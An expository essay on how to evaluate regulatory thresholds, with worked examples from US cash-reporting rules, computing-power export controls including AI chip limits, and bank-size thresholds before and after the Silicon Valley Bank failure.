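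One example is Head Start, an American programme of services for young children from poor families. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for Head Start grants. To estimate what this help achieved, Ludwig and Miller later compared child mortality in counties with poverty rates just above and just below that of the 300th county, about 59.2 percent.

The method assumes that without the rule the average outcome would have changed smoothly across the cutoff. If so, it estimates the rule's effect near the cutoff, which a reviewer needs to assess a small change to the threshold. Suppose that five in every 1,000 plants just below 50 tonnes have an accident each year, compared with two in 1,000 just above. The rule then prevents three accidents per 1,000 plants each year. If an accident costs $4 million, covering one more plant near the threshold is worth $12,000 a year. That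 is slightly more than the $10,000 cost of a report, so there is a modest case for lowering the threshold. The result wouldn't justify lowering it to five tonnes, because the estimate applies only to plants near 50. The estimate would also be misleading if another law, such as an insurance requirement, started at 50 tonnes too.

Avoidance is a more serious problem. Cattaneo and Titiunik consider the most important threat to the design to be people's ability to adjust their scores precisely. If well-organised managers keep their stocks at 49 tonnes to avoid the paperwork, the plants below the line have better managers than those above it, and a comparison of accident rates partly measures differences in management.

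Evaluators can look for avoidance by counting the cases just above and just below a threshold. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) explains that the two numbers should be roughly equal unless people control their scores precisely. If 16 of the 20 plants nearest the threshold were below it, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1 percent of the time, as with 20 coin tosses. Employee counts need more care because they are whole numbers. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) points out that the standard tests assume a score that can take any value, and that with whole numbers evaluators have to look for a weaker sign, an asymmetry around the threshold.

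### Comparing changes over time

Another approach compares how covered and uncovered cases changed after the rule began. The estimate for the hypothetical speed limit relied on it, subtracting the fall of 15 deaths a year on other roads from the fall of 30 on roads with the limit. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Effect = change in the covered group − change in the uncovered group

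A difference-in-differences study can estimate the average effect on everyone the rule covers, including firms far above the line, which a comparison at the cutoff cannot do. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) derives the formula from its assumptions. Nobody can observe how the covered group would have changed without the rule, so the evaluator uses the change in the uncovered group instead. This is valid if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. The evaluator also uses records from before the rule to represent conditions without it, so people must not have changed their behaviour in anticipation.

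Anticipation can hide much of an effect. If publicity about the coming speed limit had already made drivers more careful, deaths might have dropped from 100 to 90 before it took effect. The measured fall would then be 20 instead of 30, and subtracting the fall of 15 on other roads would leave only five. Evaluators often check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they didn't, the difference may come from anticipation, from trends that were never parallel, or from both, according to *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026).

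Thresholds are also hard to evaluate because firms can choose which side to be on. In *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) studied a Finnish payroll tax that, from 1973 to 2009, was about 2.5 percentage points higher for firms whose equipment and buildings lost more than €50,500 in value a year. An ordinary difference-in-differences analysis suggested that abolishing the higher rate had almost no effect. After correcting for firms that had stayed small to avoid the higher rate, they found that it had lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10 percent at the firms it affected.

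An invented example shows how a comparison can miss most of such a large effect. Suppose 90 firms above a tax line have 50 workers each, and another ten deliberately stay below it with ten workers each, like the ordinary small firms around them. The government abolishes the tax, and all 100 firms hire five more people. The ten cross the old line and join the larger group, whose average size is now (90 × 55 + 10 × 15) ÷ 100 = 51, up from 50. The ordinary small firms haven't changed, so comparing the two groups shows a gain of one worker per firm when the true gain was five.

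The correction is the share of newcomers in the larger group multiplied by the original gap between the groups. Here, 10 percent of 40 is four workers, which restores the missing part. Evaluators can't identify individual newcomers, but they can estimate their share from how many more firms appear above the line after the reform than ordinary trends would explain. This estimate assumes that the numbers of firms on each side would have followed parallel trends without the reform.

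### Counting the cases that crowd below the line

Avoidance makes comparisons at the cutoff unreliable, but it is also useful evidence. Bunching is an excess of cases just below a threshold, and its size indicates how strongly people want to avoid the rule. In 2023, for example, FinCEN received more than 500,000 reports about customers who seemed to be splitting cash payments to stay under the reporting threshold. Researchers have also looked for bunching among banks just below the asset thresholds in banking law.

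To measure bunching, an evaluator estimates how many cases there would be at each size without the rule, using data from sizes far enough from the threshold to be unaffected. If the estimate is 300 firms with 49 employees and there are actually 420, the excess is 120. The method assumes that the numbers would otherwise change smoothly from one size to the next and that the recorded sizes are accurate. It can show that a rule is burdensome enough to avoid, and evaluators can combine it with an economic model to estimate the burden, but it can't show whether the rule does any good.

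The best-known study of this kind, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49. At 50 employees, a French firm has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In the study's data, 12 percent of firms with 49 employees were the same size a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

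Garicano and colleagues then estimated the cost of the duties. In many countries, the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In France, the line breaks at 50 employees and continues at a lower level. They calculated from this break that the duties act like a 2.3 percent tax on the wages of every employee in a firm above the threshold. They estimated the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP given that French wages don't fall easily, compared with 1.3 percent if wages were fully flexible.

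These figures depend heavily on the model's assumption about how quickly extra workers become less productive as a firm grows. Values taken from other research give an implied tax of between 0.7 and 5.9 percent. The model also produced a negative fixed cost, as though crossing the threshold saved a firm nearly a year's pay for one worker before the 2.3 percent tax applied. Garicano and colleagues suggest that collecting information for the authorities may help firms to run themselves better. Their estimate doesn't count any wider benefits of works councils.

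*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) disputes whether most of those firms were really small. The study compared the headcounts firms gave the tax authorities with payroll records, which are harder to falsify because social security contributions depend on them. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll records. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold, and firms tended to subtract just enough people to reach 49. A wrong headcount on the tax form carried little risk, and unions often had no other public figure to use. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared number passed 49.

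Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and found similar costs, because their estimate comes mostly from the general shortage of firms above 50 and less from the spike. This answers part of the objection, but their method also assumes that firms above the threshold carry out their duties, and many evidently don't. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold has only limited effects on their performance or growth. The figure of 3.4 percent of GDP is probably too high.

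The two explanations call for different remedies. If firms avoid growing, there is a case for raising the threshold or phasing in the duties. If they grow but misreport their headcounts, the rule already misses many of the firms it was meant to cover, and the government could start by checking those headcounts against payrolls.

Even with honest records, counting firms near the threshold may greatly understate a rule's effect. A firm that decides not to grow this year starts next year from a smaller size, and these delays add up. Jysmä and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only small and large firms. Suppose 10 percent of small firms become large each year and 10 percent of large firms become small. Eventually half of all firms are large. If a rule deters one in five of the firms that would have grown, only 8 percent of small firms grow each year, and the large share settles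 at 8 ÷ (8 + 10), or about 44 percent. In Finland, they estimated that the tax had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18 percent, with the shortage extending to firms more than eight times the threshold size. They used data gathered under the tax to predict how many firms of each size there would be without it, and the numbers after abolition were close to those predicted.

### When a fixed number drifts

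A threshold that fits well at first can drift, meaning that the same number comes to cover different cases as prices or technology change. The American cash rule is an unusually clear case because nobody has changed its standard $10,000 threshold since the Treasury set it in 1972. To keep the purchasing power of such a threshold constant, a government would index it:

Indexed threshold = original threshold × (price level now ÷ price level then)

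GAO calculates that a threshold indexed to inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Prices rose by about 4 percent a year on average, which multiplied them by about seven over half a century. The number of reports grew from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, and an indexed threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Besides inflation, the increase reflects banks' use of software that is better than a human teller at adding up several small payments by the same person.

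Indexing a threshold preserves its purchasing power, but that may not be what made it useful. Agencies still open small reports, so those reports have not become worthless. In 2023 agencies opened about 2.2 percent of the reports on file for amounts under $50,000 and 3.4 percent of those for larger amounts, a fairly small difference. They also opened more reports of $20,000 or less than larger ones, because there were so many. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have eliminated 65 percent of filings in 2023, including many that agencies wanted to read.

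Congress and the Treasury are both considering a change. The House Financial Services Committee's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require an update every five years. ICBA (2026), a small-bank trade group that supports the bill, reports that the committee approved it 30 to 24 in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department might raise the threshold and consider how long a bank has known its customer. Considering the length of the relationship could reduce wrong inclusions while adding fewer misses than a higher threshold alone, provided that launderers aren't also long-standing customers.

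Inflation makes a fixed money threshold cover more cases over time. Technology can make a threshold cover too few, for example when a new process makes smaller stocks of a chemical more dangerous. A price index can't correct for that, so evaluators have to identify the target group again and check it against the threshold.

### What the data cannot settle

Even with good data on both kinds of error, evaluators must decide how to weigh them, and the debate over cash reports shows how widely they can disagree. GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce filings without making the reports less valuable to law enforcement, for example by raising the threshold. The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) disagreed, and an estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics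 FY25* (2026) adds that at least two thirds of the investigations based solely on a cash report had a main subject with at least one report below $20,000. Some of these people may also have had larger reports, so the IRS would not necessarily have missed them all under a higher threshold.

Even the cost of a wrong inclusion is uncertain. FinCEN's estimates imply that a report costs about $3.40 to file, while most of the banks that gave GAO a figure put it between $10 and $81. A $20,000 threshold would have removed about 13.6 million reports in 2023, saving $46 million at the lowest of these costs or $1.1 billion at the highest. If investigators would have opened one in 20 of those reports, the higher threshold would save between $68 and $1,620 for each report they would have opened. Better accounting could narrow that range, but it couldn't determine whether catching more money launderers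 is worth the cost, or how much weight to give to the privacy of people who move their own money lawfully. Neither agencies nor banks are well placed to decide, because agencies don't pay for the reports and banks don't investigate the crimes.

Misses are even harder to find when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because there may be no evidence of them. Suppose 20 plants that a rule doesn't cover have operated for ten years without a disaster, a total of 200 plant-years. If each plant had a 1.5 percent chance of disaster every year, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). The record is also consistent with a risk thousands of times smaller.

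The difference matters when a single disaster is very costly. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, and covering a plant costs $10,000 a year and halves the risk. Coverage is then worthwhile if the annual risk is above one in 50,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below that level, an evaluator would need about 150,000 plant-years without a disaster, which would take twenty plants 7,500 years.

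Evaluators can learn faster from near misses and deliberate tests, which produce many more observations than disasters do. But they then have to assume that small and large failures have the same causes, and that a plant behaves in a test as it would in an emergency. An average cost per miss can also be misleading. If five of six missed plants would cause $30,000 of damage each and the sixth would destroy a town, the number of misses is a poor measure of how good the threshold is. Legislators have to decide how much to pay to guard against a disaster whose probability nobody can measure well, and a reviewer can help by stating how probable the disaster would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost.

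## Computing-power limits on exports, from the 1990s to 2026

American export controls provide the longest record of reviews of a computing threshold. The United States has restricted sales of technology with both civilian and military uses since the 1940s. In the early 1990s it began to define a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Speed was a proxy for what a hostile government might do with the machine, such as design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines. The limit rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling about once a year.

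### A limit that rose almost a thousandfold

From 1984 the United States and Japan coordinated their exports of about ten named computer models, the fastest then made. In 1991 they replaced the list with a limit of 195 MTOPS, but within two years some desktop workstations exceeded it. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, recounts that an employee of Silicon Graphics, whose newer workstations counted as supercomputers, raised the problem with Bill Clinton when he visited the company in 1993. The administration proposed a limit of 2,000 MTOPS that September, but Japan would accept only 1,500.

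From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. The table shows the limits for the group that included China, Russia, India and about 50 other countries. Most of the dates and values come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | General definition of a supercomputer |
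| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian (2,000 for military buyers) |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian (6,500 for military buyers) |
| Announced February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All |
| Announced January 2001 | 85,000 | All |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | All |

Most new desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Under the 1996 limit, many of them would have needed a licence to be exported for sale in China. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government kept fixed numbers and revised them one at a time. Goodman and colleagues complained that it tended to delay each review until industry applied enough pressure.

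### A test with two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argued that such a limit is worth having only if some important military problems require fast computers, some hostile country has the expertise to use them, and governments can keep that country from getting them. They left the judgement about countries mainly to foreign-policy and intelligence officials, and quantified the other two conditions.

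The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments and manufacturers cannot keep track of. A limit below that speed burdens honest sellers without keeping the machines from anyone. Goodman and colleagues estimated it from each model's size, age and price, the number in use, whether dealers sold it, and how easily an owner could add processors. In mid-1995 the fastest machines they considered uncontrollable were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then plug in more processor boards without telling the manufacturer. They assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once many units are in use and a second-hand market has developed. They also checked the computers that Russia, China and India had built, but nearly all of those were by then slower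 than the uncontrollable Western machines.

The upper bound comes from military uses that still need more computing power than the uncontrollable machines provide. Goodman and colleagues asked the people who ran these programs what the smallest adequate computer would be, then looked up its MTOPS rating. They asked for the minimum because Americans often used more power than a job needed. Designing the F-22 fighter, for example, didn't require a supercomputer, so withholding supercomputers would not stop another country from doing similar work. They also drew on a Defense Department survey of about 700 applications.

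A defensible limit lies between the two bounds. The gap between them tends to close, because the market raises the lower bound while better algorithms lower the upper bound by reducing the computing power that a given problem needs. New military uses can reopen the gap.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000. The existing limit of 1,500 was therefore far too low. A limit of 4,500 would have been enforceable, but only for about a year. One just under 7,000 would have given up control of very few additional military uses and lasted through 1996. At 9,000, the government would have released machines suitable for developing underwater sensors and processing radar images, in return for few extra sales. At 12,000, it would also have released some suitable for military weather forecasting. The best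 choice was therefore just under 7,000, but only for a short time, since Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They recommended repeating the exercise at least once a year.

The exercise also showed that the original reasons for the limit had largely disappeared. Codebreakers could do significant work on networks of ordinary workstations, and a country building its first nuclear weapon didn't need a fast computer. The remaining reasons for a limit mostly concerned newer uses, such as processing radar data aboard aircraft. Goodman and colleagues had only about three months for the study and admitted that they had limited data on these uses.

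Three years later the follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls still viable but much weaker. It had become hard to name a use that was extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities and dependent on computers that governments could still control. When the Commerce Department's export office (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) announced the follow-up, it said the 1995 forecast had been correct. But it described that forecast as machines above 2,000 MTOPS becoming widely available by 1997. The figure in the 1995 study was 7,500 MTOPS, which was much harder to get right.

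### What the auditors objected to

The civilian limit of 7,000 adopted in 1996 met the test, but the military limit of 2,000 was well below the lowest level that Goodman and colleagues thought anyone could control. Officials could not explain how they had chosen the military limit, according to GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

The increase cut the number of export licences the government approved for these computers from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters had to work out for themselves whether a customer was civilian or military, which was especially difficult in China. In one case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in July 1998 and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

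GAO's main objection was that nobody had shown that the faster machines couldn't be controlled. Goodman and colleagues had reported companies' widely varying estimates that units become hard to track at somewhere between 200 and several thousand, and had not calculated what tracking would cost. GAO also found few alternative suppliers. Japanese and German manufacturers faced controls similar to the American ones, and China, India and Russia made only small numbers of less powerful machines. The Commerce Department replied that looking for foreign manufacturers was a Cold War approach that made little sense in global markets. That is a fair point, because an American computer can reach a hostile buyer through a dealer in a third country, but the reply included no evidence of how often this happened.

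The auditors also criticised the government for raising the limit without studying what hostile countries would do with faster computers. The Energy Department completed such a study for nuclear weapons in June 1998, two and a half years after the increase. The department concluded that China's nuclear programme had the most to gain from faster computers, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

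Congress had meanwhile required the president to justify each further increase by reporting on foreign supply, all potential military uses at the new speeds and the effect on national security. The resulting reports were incomplete. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of them. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. That figure probably overstates how many applications the increase made newly available to foreign buyers, since a program that ran on a fast machine might have worked on a slower one.

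The August report in effect applied only half of the two-bound test. It set the limit at 28,000 because the industry expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. Under the two-year assumption of 1995, such machines would not have become uncontrollable until about 2003. Officials could have argued that the market now moved faster, but they would have needed a definition to support that argument. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony given in 2000, noted that neither law nor regulation clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

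### Ordinary machines linked together

The limits applied to each computer separately, but by the late 1990s a buyer could link many ordinary computers into a cluster instead of buying one fast one. A network carried data between the computers, and software divided up the work. In 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so 20 of them had a combined theoretical speed of about 70,000. GAO reported that people had already built clusters of about that speed from readily available parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in GAO's audit was at a research centre in India.

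Goodman and colleagues had anticipated this but left clusters out of their lower bound. In 1995 the networks between workstations were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters did well on jobs that split into independent pieces, such as analysing a large set of images, but poorly on weather prediction, where each part of the calculation constantly depends on results from the others. Networks improved quickly. Los Alamos scientists told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, could build clusters, although running them well was harder.

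MTOPS had other weaknesses. GAO found that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast it could fetch data from memory. Experts meeting in December 1997 had found that ratings could be wrong by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) adds that the formula overrated machines built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. The formula had also become so complicated that experts disagreed about a machine's correct rating.

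In April 2006 the Bureau replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which the United States and Japan had proposed and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, had accepted:

Adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak calculating rate)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other, reflecting how much of its theoretical speed each kind achieves in practice. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. In the guide's example, a server with four processors, each capable of 0.0052 teraflops, has a rating of 4 × 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00624. If 256 of these servers are linked by Ethernet, a common type of network, the rating is still 0.00624 because the formula counts only one server. A Cray XT3 with the same total of 1,024 processors at the same speed is rated at about 1.6 because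 a specially designed network connects them.

The new measure therefore ranked supercomputers better but left ordinary clusters uncontrolled. This was deliberate, and reasonable by the two-bound test, because the Bureau could still monitor sales of a Cray but had no practical way to stop people from buying servers and network cables.

### Chips designed to fit under the line

Clusters became the normal way to train AI models, and on October 7, 2022, the Bureau issued a rule on the chips inside them. The rule required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip exceeded limits on both arithmetic and communication. The arithmetic limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The communication limit was 600 gigabytes per second on the chip's connections to other chips. Limiting communication made sense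 because a developer training a large model has to spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, with scores of 4,992 and 600. About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It then sold its next chip, the H100, outside China and a version with a slower connection, the H800, in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The slower connection made the engineering harder but did not prevent the training.

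In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the communication limit and introduced two measures:

Total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per operation

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip now fell under the main controls if it had a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density (performance divided by chip area) of at least 5.92. The density condition stops a buyer from replacing one large chip with several small ones. For example, three chips that each score 1,600 on 270 square millimetres together match one chip that scores 4,800 on 810, but each is still covered because its density is about 5.93. A further set of limits, with lighter licensing terms for some destinations, began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with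 a density of 3.2.

| Nvidia chip | Connection (GB per second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

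Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 revision, with performance just below 2,400 and density just below 3.2. This is a form of bunching that an evaluator can detect from the manufacturer's specifications, with little need for statistics. The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic but moved data to and from memory faster. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, but the 2023 measures did not account for it.

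In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, citing its memory and connection speeds. This was a designation that left the general limits unchanged. In July the government said it would grant the licences. It also abandoned a broader rule from January 2025 that would have limited chip exports to most of the world.

In January 2026 the Bureau relaxed its presumption that it would refuse licences to sell the most powerful chips to China. It agreed to consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits covered Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The 4,800 limit still determined which chips needed a licence, but applications for chips below the new limits now had a realistic chance of approval. The administration had decided to accept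 more risk in return for sales. Unlike the MTOPS increases, the change cannot be explained by the old limit having become unenforceable.

### Why a higher number is not always the remedy

The limit of 1,500 MTOPS had become outdated, and the government could fix that by raising it. By 2000 the measure itself was outdated, and raising the limit would not have helped, because a per-machine limit at any level misses clusters of machines that are each below it. The A800 was a different problem, because Nvidia had changed its product in response to the rule. The rule was about a month old, so neither its limit nor its measure had had time to become outdated.

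More frequent reviews help least in that last case, because a company can redesign a chip faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. The 2023 revision came a year after the original rule. A designation is quicker, but as the H20 episode shows, a decision about one company's product is easy to reverse and gives that company a reason to lobby for the reversal.

### What differs for AI training

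Export controls cover hardware that changes hands, and they fail if a foreign buyer can get the same hardware elsewhere. Laws that set thresholds for training AI models instead regulate developers' own conduct, for example by requiring them to test their models or report on them. The lower bound therefore has no direct equivalent in these laws. If a hundred companies become able to train a model above the threshold, the law may cover too many of them, but a government can still enforce it against those within its jurisdiction.

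MTOPS and the chip measures are speeds, whereas training compute is a total, which a data centre half as fast can reach in twice the time. Linking many small machines, which got around the MTOPS limits, doesn't reduce that total. Nor does using slower chips, so neither method would by itself take a model below a training threshold. Training compute is harder for an official to check, however, because the records of a training run belong to the developer, while a chip's speed can be checked against its published specifications or by testing a sample.

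The upper bound applies better to AI models. Goodman and colleagues listed the uses that worried them, found the least computing power each needed, and expected that minimum to fall as algorithms improved. A reviewer could do the same for dangerous AI capabilities by finding the smallest training run that produces each one and checking whether that run still exceeds the threshold.

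## Bank-size thresholds before and after the failures of 2023

Congress raised the main size threshold in banking law because it had decided that the rule covered many banks whose failure would do little wider damage, whereas the United States kept raising its limits on computer exports because ordinary computers overtook them. The banking change took effect in stages from 2018, and in March 2023 a bank that had benefited from it collapsed.

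### The $50 billion line

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, Congress wanted stricter rules for banks whose failure could harm the whole financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 identified them by total assets. A bank holding company, which owns one or more banks, had to meet "enhanced prudential standards" once it had $50 billion in assets. These included stricter requirements for capital and liquid assets, a "living will" explaining how the company could fail without a rescue, and annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimated the company's losses in an imagined recession. Lighter requirements began at $10 billion.

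Critics objected that size is a poor measure of systemic risk. One bank with $60 billion in assets may lend to local businesses, while another of the same size trades derivatives with dozens of large banks and would pass its losses on to all of them. International regulators already scored the world's largest banks on five measures: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard the bank would be to replace. Even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, came to think the $50 billion threshold was too low.

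### What banks would give up to stay small

Banks that lobby against a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. So Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, inferred the cost from the bunching of banks just below the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. According to Columbia Business School, they used 19 years of regulatory filings by banks and holding companies, from before and after the 2010 act.

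A bank that would naturally have grown to $51 billion loses little by stopping at $49.9 billion, but one that would have grown to $100 billion would lose far too much. Somewhere between them is a marginal bank, for which staying small and complying are equally expensive. To locate it, Alvero and colleagues assumed that without the rules the number of banks would fall with size according to a power law. They also allowed for random differences between the size a bank aims for and the size it reports, then chose the cost that best fitted the actual sizes. Their formula can be written as:

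Cost of the rules as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + ln r) ÷ r

Here r is the marginal bank's natural size divided by the threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the marginal bank at the $50 billion threshold would otherwise have had $55 billion, r is 1.1 and the rules cost about 0.4 percent of profit. At $60 billion, r is 1.2 and the rules cost about 1.5 percent. Shrinking slightly costs a bank very little, so even a fairly cheap rule can produce visible bunching.

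Alvero and colleagues found that the costs of crossing the $50 billion line were substantial but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This weakens the case against the line but doesn't settle it, because bunching (banks clustering just below the line) doesn't show what the public gains from a rule. The estimate may also miss banks that slowed their growth long before reaching the line, as Jysmä and colleagues found with Finnish firms.

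### The 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's choices

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, signed on May 24, 2018, raised the main asset threshold for enhanced prudential standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets got relief immediately. For those between $100 billion and $250 billion, most of the standards would lapse after 18 months unless the Federal Reserve kept them.

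Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018 because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. The American economy grew by about 37 percent in nominal terms between 2010 and 2018, so an increase that only kept pace with growth would have brought the threshold to roughly $69 billion.

The Federal Reserve used its discretion in the "tailoring" rule of 2019, which sorted large banks into categories beginning at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. A bank could also move up a category based on other measures, such as its cross-border business or short-term borrowing in financial markets. This partly answered the objection that size alone is too crude. But none of the measures included how much of a bank's money came from uninsured depositors, who have the most reason to run.

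It is difficult to tell whether the newly exempt banks took more risks. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) re-examines a 2023 study that compared banks of $50 billion to $250 billion with banks of $10 billion to $50 billion. The smaller banks also got some relief in 2018, so the comparison shows the effect of the larger banks' extra relief, not of the whole reform. The re-examination measures risk by the growth of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. Government bonds add nothing to that total, whatever their maturity, so a bank could take on a lot of interest-rate risk without appearing riskier.

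### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

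On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on the sale of securities and tried to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10, when regulators closed it. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022.

Two days later the government invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect uninsured depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also just failed. Officials may have been too cautious in a panic, but they judged two banks well below $250 billion to be dangerous to the system, without reference to the threshold. A lower threshold would not have brought Signature or First Republic, which failed in May, under the enhanced standards, because the standards applied only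 to holding companies and neither bank had one.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent had more than $100 billion in assets, so it still faced some extra requirements. The table shows the main requirements that the 2019 rule had removed or weakened.

| Requirement | Earlier rules | 2019 rule | What the earlier rule would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Applied in full | Did not apply | A shortfall of about 9 percent in December 2022 and 17 percent in February 2023 |
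| Counting unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Required | Optional | About $2 billion less capital, out of roughly $14 billion |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year | Every second year, with the first due in 2024 | Probably little, because the scenarios of those years had interest rates falling |

The liquidity figures are the Federal Reserve's own, from a passage of its 2023 review that the blog Jabberwocking quotes. They refer to this ratio, which must be at least 100 percent:

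Liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net withdrawals expected in 30 days of stress

Before 2019, the liquidity rule applied in full to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank was below the asset threshold, but the rule would have covered it because of its foreign exposure. Weakening the rule was largely the Federal Reserve's decision, since the 2018 law allowed it to keep stricter requirements for a bank of this size.

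### Two readings of the failure

The Federal Reserve (2023) finished its own review seven weeks after the collapse. Its cover letter called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The review's *Key Takeaways* add that the tailoring rule and a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards, increased complexity and made supervisors less assertive. On this reading, raising the threshold removed safeguards that would have mattered.

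According to the review, stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

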